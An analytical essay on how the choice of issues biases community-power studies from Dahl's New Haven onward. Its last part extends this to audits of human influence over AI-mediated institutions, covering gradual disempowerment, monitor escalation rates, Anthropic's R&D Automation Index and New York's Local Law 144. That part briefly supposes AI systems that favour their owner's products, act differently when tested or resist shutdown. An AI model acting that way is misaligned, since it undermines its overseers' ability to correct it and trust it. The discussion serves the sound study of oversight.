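Petras thought jobs and income were the largest omission. He argued that most people cared about them far more than about the issues Dahl chose, and that corporations made the decisions. The team could have tested the claim about what people cared about, because its survey of the city's voters, archived as *New Haven Community Study, 1959* (Dahl and Flanigan 1984), asked detailed questions about major local problems. But the researchers drew the sample from lists of registered voters, deliberately underrepresenting adults who didn't vote, and when someone on the list had left New Haven, they substituted another person from the same ward. A family that clearance had pushed out of the city by 1959 therefore could not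 have appeared in the survey.

The second half of Petras's argument would make the choice among city issues almost irrelevant. He reasoned that as firms became national, the people who ran them cared less about local office, so men of lower status could hold it. Douglas Rae, a Yale political scientist who had worked in the city's government, reached a related conclusion in *City* (2003) with much more evidence about New Haven. He describes how cars, the movement of industry and the growth of suburbs had weakened the city before Lee took office, so that even a very able mayor could not restore it. Rae's history suggests that whoever prevailed in city hall controlled less of the city's future than the scale of the renewal program implied, though it doesn't show that a local elite was in charge.

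Clarissa Hayward's *De-Facing Power* (2000) takes this further by comparing two Connecticut schools, one in a poor urban neighborhood and one in an affluent suburb. She found that teachers and pupils in each acted within limits that nobody in the school had set. Some of those limits came from the boundary between city and suburb, which separates poor pupils from wealthy taxpayers. No New Haven board decided where that boundary ran, so no list of New Haven decisions would include it. The boundary was also hardly a public issue in the 1950s; Connecticut's main lawsuit over separate city and suburban schools, *Sheff v. O'Neill*, began in 1989.

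Hayward defines power as the boundaries that shape what people can do, whereas Dahl asked who gets a proposal adopted or stopped. A larger sample of decisions can't settle which of these to study, but it can help with taxes and displacement, where identifiable people wanted different things from the same government.

### Wider samples in Syracuse and the small towns

In *Locating Leaders in Local Communities* (1963), Linton Freeman and three colleagues compared ways of finding leaders in Syracuse, New York. With informants' help, they cut a long list of local issues to 39 decisions, which covered government, business, education and other parts of community life. They measured power mainly by participation in those decisions. They then compared the most active participants with people who had a reputation for leadership, held high formal positions or were busy in voluntary associations.

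Reputation and formal position identified largely the same people, mostly the heads of big organizations. The people most active in decisions were often different, and many were officials or employees of those organizations. This difference counts against the reputational method less than it seems to, because Freeman's team found that the reputed leaders headed the most active organizations when it counted participation by organization instead of by person.

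The same 39 decisions therefore support two accounts of power in Syracuse. If a bank's vice-president attends every meeting about a new hospital, a researcher can credit him or the bank's president, who may have sent him. Studying more issues doesn't help the researcher choose between them. Participation is also a weaker measure than Dahl's, because someone can take part in a dozen decisions and lose every time. A companion project, *Decisions in Syracuse* (1961), reconstructed cases in more detail and concluded that there were about as many decision centers as important decision areas, close to what Dahl reported.

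For *Men at the Top* (1964), Robert Presthus studied two small towns in New York State he called Edgewood and Riverview. He chose five important decisions in each, on matters such as hospitals, schools and new industry, and measured power both by who took part in them and by who had a reputation for power. In both towns a small number of people made the decisions. Businessmen were more prominent in Edgewood, and elected officials were more prominent in Riverview, which depended more on outside government money. Presthus thought neither town had the wide participation pluralist theory called for.

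Presthus included hospitals and industry, where private groups can lead without holding office. A study limited to public programs would probably have made officials look stronger. But his standard of pluralism was also more demanding than Dahl's. Dahl himself had said that only a handful of people in any area had much direct influence. *Who Rules in Local Communities* (Rice, 1982), a review of the dispute, quotes Presthus's explanation that where sociologists found monopoly and called it elitism, political scientists found oligopoly and gave it a more flattering name.

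Aaron Wildavsky also studied a small town, Oberlin in Ohio, and covered a wide range of issues, including a new water system, zoning codes, charity appeals, low-income housing, nominations, industrial development and parking. He concluded that the town was pluralist. His and Presthus's results make it unlikely that adding different kinds of issues pushes every study toward the same answer.

### Twenty-nine issues in Lawrence

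The broadest of these tests of Dahl's approach took place in Lawrence, Kansas. In *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, Schumaker (1991) studied 29 issues that arose there between 1977 and 1987. He deliberately included routine issues and what he called nonissues as well as controversial ones. He interviewed 239 participants, and his project surveyed more than 2,000 citizens.

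Schumaker measured power by comparing what different groups wanted with what the city did. He concluded that elected representatives and citizens had more influence than economic elites, bureaucrats or the leaders of groups. But he found that where participants divided along lines such as class, the more advantaged side usually won. He thought these inequalities had at least arguably legitimate explanations, and he admitted that some readers found this view too favorable to the city's existing arrangements.

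Three of his cases show how much the answer can depend on which few issues are studied. In 1979 the city commission approved a parking lot on the site of an old toy factory, although 58 percent of citizens with a clear opinion opposed it. In 1982 a new commissioner asked the city manager to resign. Critics saw the manager as the boss of a pro-growth machine, but the Chamber of Commerce and 70 percent of the citizens who knew about the dispute supported the manager, who kept the job. Soon afterward residents of East Lawrence, most of them women, persuaded the commission to tighten the zoning on much of their neighborhood. The vote was three to two, and developers who owned some of the land opposed the change.

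A researcher who studied only the parking lot would conclude that business interests beat public opinion, while one who studied only East Lawrence would conclude that an organized neighborhood could beat developers. The manager's survival fits either theory, because business leaders and most informed citizens wanted the same outcome.

That last case also shows a weakness in Schumaker's measure, which credits two groups when an outcome matches the wishes of both, even if one of them had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that citizens and business leaders agreed on 20 of 28 issues and got what they wanted on all 20, and that citizens won six of the other eight. Citizens would succeed on 26 issues and business on 22, which looks almost even, although citizens won three times as often when the two disagreed. A study of 28 issues may include eight such disagreements to examine, while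 a study of three may include none.

Schumaker grouped his issues into six fields: the structure and leadership of government (three issues), economic development (six), neighborhood protection (four), social liberties (four), public services and welfare (seven), and the downtown (five). A team that followed Dahl's choice as closely as possible would probably have studied downtown, services and leadership, and so missed the East Lawrence victory, which fell under neighborhood protection. Studying only a few fields can hide the successes of people with few resources as well as their defeats.

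Covering so many issues makes it hard to miss a powerful group entirely. A random draw of 29 would miss a group that led in a fifth of a city's issues only about one time in 650. Schumaker did not claim a purely random draw, so his actual risk of missing such a group was different. Lawrence in the 1980s was also much smaller than New Haven and had no renewal program on New Haven's scale. His result shows that a pluralist finding can hold across a wide set of issues, and that the same set can reveal inequalities between social groups.

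### Gary, where the issue came late

Apart from Schumaker's nonissues, all of these studies began with something people had raised in public. Matthew Crenson studied why an issue might not be raised in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He compared two neighboring steel cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary. Both had filthy air, but East Chicago passed an ordinance to control it in 1949 and Gary did not pass one until 1962.

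U.S. Steel largely created Gary, while several companies operated in East Chicago. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation for power helped keep air pollution off Gary's political agenda with little action by the company, because officials and activists expected trouble from it and acted accordingly. Using interviews with leaders in 51 cities, he then found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

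A decisional study of Gary in 1955 would have had no clean-air ordinance to examine. Crenson could see the gap because a similar city nearby had already adopted one. His comparison of communities, a method McFarland had recommended, is the best answer to Wolfinger's complaint that suppressed issues can't be studied.

Pluralists can still object to Crenson's study. The people of Gary may have accepted dirty air because they feared for their jobs, which would make the delay a reasonable choice under bad conditions. Someone who thinks the company created those conditions will still call that power. Gary also had a strong party organization, whereas East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance, so comparing the two cities can't show which difference caused the delay. Crenson's evidence from 51 cities helps with this problem, but it relies on informants' opinions about who was powerful,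 the kind of evidence that Dahl had rejected in Hunter's work.

### Whether the method predicts the finding

If the choice of method or issues decides the answer, the effect should appear across many studies. In a 1966 review, Walton compared 33 studies covering 55 communities and linked the reputational method to findings of elites and the decisional method to findings of pluralism. Sociologists had mostly used the reputational method, and political scientists the decisional one. Rice quotes Walton's conclusion that a researcher's discipline tends to determine the method, which tends to determine the resulting picture of power.

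This finding is serious, but it has several possible explanations. The methods may produce the results, or researchers from each discipline may have studied different kinds of places or applied different standards to the same evidence. A table with invented counts shows how the choice of places could create the whole pattern. It covers 40 studies, 20 by each method, and each entry gives the number that reported an elite.

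| Place studied | Reputational studies reporting an elite | Decisional studies reporting an elite |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company towns | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 |
| Diversified cities | 1 of 4 | 4 of 16 |
| All places | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Overall, reputational studies find elites nearly twice as often. Within each kind of place, though, both methods find them at the same rate, 75 percent in company towns and 25 percent in diversified cities. The difference in the bottom row arises only because the reputational researchers studied mostly company towns. Real studies differ in many such ways at once, and a few dozen are too few to separate the causes.

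The effect of the choice of issues is even harder to isolate, because only decisional researchers choose issues, so the number of issues varies with the method. *Community Power Studies* adds that differences between the disciplines overlap with ideological ones, so a researcher's politics may influence all of these choices. Anton (1963) argued in *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics* that the two schools were studying different things. In his account, the reputational researchers were examining the structure of roles behind a community's policies, so their results could differ from the pluralists' without either being wrong.

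A larger collection, *Comparative Study of Community Power Research, 1920-1964* (Gilbert, 2008), records the methods of 166 studies, the number and scope of the issues they covered, the researchers' education and the features of each community. Someone could use these data to compare decisional studies of three issues with decisional studies of twenty, in cities of similar size. That would address the New Haven question more directly than Walton's comparison of methods does, but it would still rely on published reports, in which researchers chose both the issues and the words that coders later had to interpret.

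A study's conclusion can be hard to code as elitist or pluralist. Rice says that Kent Jennings studied Atlanta after Hunter and found pluralism where Hunter had found an elite. Who Rules America?, Domhoff's website, cites the same study by Jennings among the evidence that Hunter was right. In a count of elitist and pluralist studies, Rice would therefore code Jennings's study as pluralist, and Domhoff would code it as elitist.

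There is some evidence that the methods agree more often than the dispute implies. Domhoff says they usually agree, and cites a study of Dallas in which three methods led to the same conclusion. Rice reports that L. Vaughn Blankenship found considerable overlap between reputed and active leaders in two small New York communities. Syracuse is a counterexample, at least for individuals. In a small town the same few people may both head the organizations and attend the meetings, while in a large city the heads may delegate attendance to others.

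Aiken and Alford (1968), in *Community Structure and Mobilization*, report that Aiken had used the old case studies to sort 31 communities into four types of power structure, from a single pyramid to an amorphous pattern, and compared how much federal money they had won. Cities with more dispersed power had obtained more for renewal, public housing and poverty programs. On that evidence, New Haven's enormous program fits a pluralist city slightly better than a city with one ruling group.

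The hint is weak, because the correlations ran from .16 to .43 and even the strongest accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation. Amos Hawley had found the opposite for urban renewal, using the share of managers, officials and proprietors in the population as a sign of how widely power was spread. Aiken took his four types from the published case studies, so any bias in their methods or choice of issues carried over into his comparison.

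### What each way of choosing issues misses

Rice quotes Michael Aiken and Paul Mott's complaint that the decisional method leaves several basic questions unsettled, including which issues are essential, what time span to use and how to sample. The answers differ across the studies above. The main rules for choosing issues differ in what they leave out and how much work they take.

| Rule for choosing issues | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
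|---|---|---|
| Stated importance, as in New Haven | Cheap or obscure matters, and favors that are valuable to a few people | Low for the choice itself, high for each reconstruction |
| Informants' nominations | Whatever the informants ignore, take for granted or want to hide | Low, if the informants are varied |
| A full list of public issues | Private decisions and grievances that nobody raised | Long searches of minutes and newspapers |
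| Random sampling from such a list | Rare but major decisions, unless the researcher samples them separately | The full list, plus work on many trivial cases |
| Comparison between cities | Matters that every city suppresses or ignores | Fieldwork in several places and a search for similar cities |

Asking informants would probably have changed less in New Haven than Domhoff suggests. Hunter asked his Atlanta informants to name two major issues before the community, and found that local leaders cared most about acquiring land and putting up buildings. Domhoff thinks this is typical, because he regards local power structures as coalitions of people who profit from more intensive use of land. If he is right, New Haven's business leaders would have named redevelopment, which Dahl had already chosen. They might have added taxes, but they would have been much less likely to mention rents on Oak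 Street, so a researcher would have needed to ask tenants as well.

A full list of issues protects better against a researcher's own interests, but it takes a lot of work. Schumaker's 239 interviews come to about eight per issue. He paid most of the costs himself, and more than fifty students helped with his surveys.

Surveys are an easier way to find what such a list leaves out. In *Participation, Political Structure, and Concurrence*, Hansen used parallel questions about community problems, asked of citizens, heads of government and other leaders in 64 smaller American communities, to measure how far their answers agreed. A problem that many citizens but few leaders name is a good candidate for a missing issue. Dahl and Flanigan had already asked New Haven's voters questions of this kind in their 1959 survey. Asking the Notables, the officials and a separate sample of nonvoters the same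 questions would have produced a list of disagreements before anyone chose a case.

### A study that could have settled it

Dahl's conclusion that no single elite ran everything probably did not depend much on his choice of three areas. Adding displacement, race or policing would have produced few obvious cases of the Notables defeating the mayor. Studies of Syracuse, Oberlin and Lawrence also suggest that leaders often differ from one issue to the next when researchers examine a wide range of issues, though the towns Presthus studied are a reason not to treat this as a rule. Of the issues Dahl left out, taxation could have weakened his conclusion the most, because it might have shown that the Notables regularly got their way in one field.

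Dahl's more general claims about how influence was spread depend much more on the three areas, because he did not reconstruct decisions on taxes or follow the people whom urban renewal displaced. The result also depends on the period he studied, which included Lee's rise but ended before the protests.

A better but larger study was possible in 1959. The team could have listed the previous decade's public decisions from minutes, budgets and newspapers, sorted them by who held formal authority, and drawn about 30 from across these categories, including tax and budget decisions. At Schumaker's rate per decision, that would have taken about 250 interviews. The researchers could then have applied Dahl's 1958 test to each decision, recording the wishes of affected residents as well as those of other groups. A smaller comparison with two or three similar New England cities would have shown which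 disputes were common elsewhere but absent in New Haven.

The team would also have had to say beforehand which results would count against its view. If the Notables had won most of their disagreements with the mayor over taxes and assessments, Dahl could not have ranked them with half a dozen other groups. His account of dispersed inequalities would have failed for the residents of places like Oak Street if they had lost over housing, schools and jobs alike, regardless of who was winning among the city's leaders.

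## How the choice of issues would bias an audit of human influence over AI-mediated institutions

An audit of human influence over an AI-mediated institution would measure how far people's choices determine what the institution does. The auditor would work much as Dahl's team did, examining particular decisions to find out whether they would have gone differently if the people involved had chosen differently. No published audit appears to apply the New Haven debate to AI, so the argument that its lessons carry over is untested.

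### Why anyone wants such an audit

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with what they want by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need their labor and cooperation. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them cooperating. If AI systems replace those people, the government has less reason to care what they want, even if the voting rules stay the same. On this account, people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system seeking power.

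The loss of human influence might be hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still pass the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end human control, likewise warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. An auditor therefore can't learn who determines decisions from an organization chart.

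*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who doubt that assumption can also use audits, since repeated audits could show human influence holding steady.

So far the literature mostly proposes what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending and the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. The word "major" raises the problem that Polsby's criteria left open. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes measuring, in software operations, how many actions AI tools initiate and how often people override them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the field still needs a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment.

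*Gradual Disempowerment* covers the economy, culture and states. It says that similar arguments could be made about research or law, but that these three areas seem enough to establish the nature and severity of the danger. That reasoning suits the paper's purpose, because a few examples can show that a danger is plausible. But an auditor who wants to report how much influence people keep across an institution needs areas that resemble the ones left out.

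### Areas where a person signs

Choosing issue areas by formal authority favors a finding of human influence, much as choosing the public schools favored a finding that school officials led. Suppose a city's planning commission votes on every large building application, and an AI system writes the report and recommendation that the commissioners read first. An auditor who picks planning because named people are accountable for it will find a human vote behind every permit. The same city may let software choose which buildings its inspectors visit, without any vote, and an audit of planning alone would not cover those choices.

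If the commissioners vote for the recommendation in 98 cases out of 100, they may be approving whatever they receive, or the system may have learned from past votes what they will accept. Dahl and his critics had the same disagreement about why the Citizens Action Commission never vetoed Mayor Lee's proposals. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* predicts that under weak safeguards, approval chains will increasingly ratify decisions instead of reconstructing them, but a low override rate alone can't show that this has happened.

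An auditor can run a test that Dahl could not. She takes closed applications, reverses some of the recommendations along with their reasoning, and asks commissioners who never saw those cases to decide them as an exercise. If they accept most of the reversed recommendations, their votes add little to the system's judgment. If they usually reject them, the 98 percent agreement mainly shows that the system predicts their decisions well. The exercise would probably make the commissioners look more careful than they usually are, because they are likely to read more closely when they know an auditor is watching than at the end of a long meeting.

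### Areas chosen for visibility or cost

Suppose a health insurer's executives negotiate ten hospital contracts a year, each worth $50 million, while an AI system decides two million claims averaging $400. An auditor who ranks single decisions by cost will study the contracts and find that people are in charge. But the contracts total $500 million and the claims $800 million, so the audit misses most of the money.

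Ranking whole types of decision by their total cost corrects this mistake. Dahl did something similar when he chose education and redevelopment by the size of their budgets. Ranking by cost doesn't help with decisions that move no money directly, such as which complaints a clerk reads first, or with types of decision that cost little in total but ruin a few people.

Routine decisions can be extremely numerous. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions made in August 2026 by its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. An automated monitor blocked about 21,000 of these decisions, or one in 47,000. The company's systems also flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and escalate about 50 of them to people.

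An auditor who studied those 50 cases would find that a person reviewed every one, because only escalated cases made the list. That would reveal very little about the other flagged transcripts, and even less about the unflagged ones. The figures also don't measure all human oversight at Anthropic, since employees direct and check agents in their ordinary work.

### What an AI system or its owner has at stake

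Bachrach and Baratz objected to the choice of education as an issue because the Notables had little reason to care about New Haven's schools. An auditor could make the same mistake in a school district that uses one firm's AI system for timetables, tutoring and purchasing advice. If she studies only holiday dates and lunch menus, she will find that officials get their way whenever they disagree with the system, but neither the system nor the firm has much reason to resist them on these matters.

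The firm's stake is fairly easy to identify, because it comes from revenue, data and legal liability. The auditor could look at how the district decided whether to renew the firm's contract, how much pupil data to give it, and whether to tell parents about faults. A decision to switch to a rival would be a particularly good test if the district needed the old firm's help to transfer its records.

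An AI system's stakes are harder to identify, since it may have no interests at all. The auditor can leave that question open and use what the developers trained the system to increase as a substitute. If they rewarded the tutoring system for minutes of use, a proposal to limit pupils' time on it is a more informative case than the lunch menu. She can also look for steady tendencies in the system's behavior. For example, she could give it the same purchasing question many times with the suppliers' names swapped and check whether it keeps favoring its owner's products. The audit should also include decisions to shut the system down, retrain it or cut its access, even if it shows no sign of resisting, because those are the decisions in which people most need to prevail.

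None of these substitutes is fully reliable. Training can produce behavior its designers did not intend, and a system may act differently in a test than in use.

The New Haven objection also has a limit. An auditor needs cases with something at stake to learn who prevails when people conflict with the system or the firm, but she doesn't need them to learn whether people's choices determine the outcome. When the Notables ignored the schools, other people ran them, but an AI system that has no preference about which pupils get extra tutoring may still decide the matter, because the staff have stopped checking its lists. Dahl's 1958 test, which required opposed preferences, would miss this loss of human influence entirely, although it is the kind that *Gradual Disempowerment* mainly describes.

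### A benefits office with 10,000 decisions

An audit's answer can change a lot with the choice of issues, even when the facts stay the same. For example, a hypothetical benefits office makes 10,000 decisions of three kinds in one year. Here, people "determine" a decision if choosing differently would have changed the outcome.

| Kind of decision | Number | People determine | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
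| Policy decisions | 100 | 90 | 90 percent |
| Appeals | 900 | 450 | 50 percent |
| Routine rulings | 9,000 | 180 | 2 percent |
| All decisions | 10,000 | 720 | 7.2 percent |

An auditor who studies only policy would report that people determine 90 percent of the office's decisions, but across all decisions the figure is 7.2 percent. The distortion is the same as in the example of the mayor studied only on issues where city hall leads, but larger.

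The office's director could reply that a policy decision matters far more than a single ruling. If each policy decision has a weight of 100, people get 9,000 + 450 + 180 = 9,630 points out of 10,000 + 900 + 9,000 = 19,900, or about 48 percent. With a weight of 108, they would get exactly half. The weight is a judgment of importance, and Polsby's criteria don't supply it. A claimant who loses her rent money because of one ruling may think 100 to 1 is far too high.

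The director could also argue that people determine many routine rulings indirectly, because they wrote the rules that the AI system applies. Suppose that 6,000 of the 9,000 rulings follow so plainly from the rules that any competent clerk would reach the same answer, and that people determined the relevant rule in 90 percent of these. Suppose also that the 180 rulings people determined directly are all among the other 3,000. Crediting people with the extra 5,400 rulings raises the unweighted figure from 7.2 to 61.2 percent. This is reasonable, but an auditor who counts this way shouldn't also multiply the policy decisions by 100. Doing both would count the policies twice, as happens when a nomination is credited with everything the mayor later does.

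An auditor who is worried about AI can make the opposite error by sampling only the heavily automated routine rulings. She will then report that people determine 2 percent of decisions, which is too low with or without the weights.

The choice of cases can also bias comparisons of human and AI judgment. Tom's Hardware's *anthropic warns ai self improvement could end in lost human control* describes a study by Anthropic in which AI models chose a better next step than a human researcher 64 percent of the time. Anthropic had picked the 129 moments in the study because the human's choice left room for improvement. Suppose these came from 1,000 moments and the models did better in only 10 percent of the other 871. Their overall rate would then be about 17 percent. The published figure is useful for judging moments when researchers had chosen poorly, but as a general rate it would badly understate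 how well they choose.

Convenience can also bias the choice of issues. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, focuses on one form of individual disempowerment because it is tractable. It found that the potential for disempowerment had grown over time in feedback from users. The reasons remain uncertain, and a change in which users send feedback could produce the same trend.

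### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic created the R&D Automation Index to measure AI's share of the work. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

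The ratings follow a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Raj explains that at AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

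In *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes how Anthropic chose what to count. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

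Starting from thousands of recorded tasks protects much better against picking convenient cases than choosing three areas by their importance does. But it still misses work that leaves little trace in documents, such as a conversation in which two researchers drop an idea.

The headline figure also depends on how much weight each category gets. Suppose, with invented shares, that Claude led in 98 of the 378 finest categories. Weighting the categories equally gives 26 percent. If those 98 categories held 9,000 of the 15,000 tasks, weighting by tasks would give 60 percent. If they took up a tenth of the company researchers' time, weighting by time would give 10 percent. An index of human influence would need another set of weights, because a decision to start a large training run can matter more than thousands of bug fixes.

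Using Claude to rate Claude's own role raises the same problem Domhoff saw in Dahl's reliance on Lee's circle for the history of redevelopment. Claude could overstate or understate its role, and comparing the two Claude models' ratings would not reveal a bias they share. Anthropic could check for such a bias by having outside researchers rate a few hundred of the tasks, chosen at random, without seeing Claude's ratings.

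The scale records who carries out the work, so even a perfectly accurate index would not imply that people determine the other 74 percent. A supervisor at AL4 may have chosen the question and may reject the answer, while a researcher at AL3 may direct every step but base each direction on a suggestion from Claude. The index is better suited to following the pace of AI development, the purpose for which Anthropic offers it, than to measuring human influence.

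An index of research work also does not show whose influence survives. Even if Anthropic's staff determined every research decision, people outside the company might have no say in any of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its own scale of effective human influence, which runs from 0 to 1, similarly does not show how that influence is distributed among people.

### New York City's Local Law 144

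Laws also determine which issues auditors study. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The audit doesn't measure human influence, but whether the law covers a tool depends on how much influence people have over the decision.

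The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives a tool's score 30 percent of the weight, and an interview and references 35 percent each, therefore falls outside the law.

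The tool may still determine who gets the job. Suppose that interviewers and referees rate nearly everyone between 7 and 8 out of 10, while the tool's scores run from 1 to 10. The tool can then separate two candidates by up to 2.7 points, while the interview and references together can separate them by only 0.7, even though the tool has the smallest official weight.

The law also doesn't cover tools that employers use only to set pay, assign shifts or choose whom to dismiss. The city has said that employers don't need a bias audit to search a résumé database for people who haven't applied for a job, though such a search can determine who hears about the job.

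Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not conclude that the others had broken New York City's Local Law 144, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tools. City officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases (New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, 2025).

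The 18 reports are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in New York. An employer whose tool would do badly in an audit has a reason to decide that the tool is exempt. The same incentive would affect an audit of human influence if institutions could exempt any decision they described as human-led.

### Who chooses, and from what list

Before choosing any cases, an auditor could have the institution publish a list of every type of decision it makes, with the number of each, who signs them and which AI systems contribute. Outsiders could then see what the audit left out, whereas Dahl's readers could not see what his study left out. Compiling the list and keeping it current takes staff time. The list may also omit things that nobody at the institution thinks of as decisions, such as the order of a queue or the default answer on a form. Checking it against the AI systems' logs would catch some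 of these omissions, but would not reveal proposals that nobody made.

With a list, the auditor can sample at random within each type, a method called stratified sampling. A simple random sample of 300 decisions from the benefits office would contain about three policy decisions, and about one time in twenty it would contain none. If she instead studies all 100 policy decisions and random samples of 100 appeals and 100 routine rulings, she can estimate a rate for each type and combine the rates using whatever weights a reader prefers. Her estimate for all decisions would have a standard error of only about 1.3 percentage points. But the method requires correct totals for each type, and cases within a type can differ greatly.

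The auditor should also investigate areas named by critics, because claimants' lawyers, unions and an ombudsman will know of disputes that the office's own categories hide. But critics will tend to name the worst cases, and people without a lawyer or a union may have nobody to name theirs. The auditor should report the cases critics name separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort its rates.

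An audit works better if someone other than the audited body chooses the issues. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that empirical evidence about the automation of AI research currently depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that ideally a third party would survey and interview company staff.

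A recent review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can publish criticism that a company auditing itself would have little incentive to publish, though outsiders can still face limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

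Anthropic nevertheless had the right to redact nonpublic information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR also faced a selection problem of its own. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that its index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may therefore exaggerate the real improvement.

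| Option | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of all decision types | Staff time to compile and update it | Omits unrecognized decisions and proposals nobody made |
| Stratified random sampling | A full list, plus work on many dull cases | Depends on correct totals and sensible categories |
| Areas named by critics | Interviews with many outside groups | Favors the worst cases and organized complainants |
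| Choice by an outside body | Access, expertise and independent funding | The audited body may control access and publication |

An auditor who plans to repeat the exercise also has to fix what counts as one decision. Suppose the benefits office replaces its AI system, and the new one logs each routine ruling as ten steps. The office now records 91,000 decisions instead of 10,000. If people still determine the same 720 decisions, their share falls from 7.2 percent to 0.8 percent, although nobody has lost influence.
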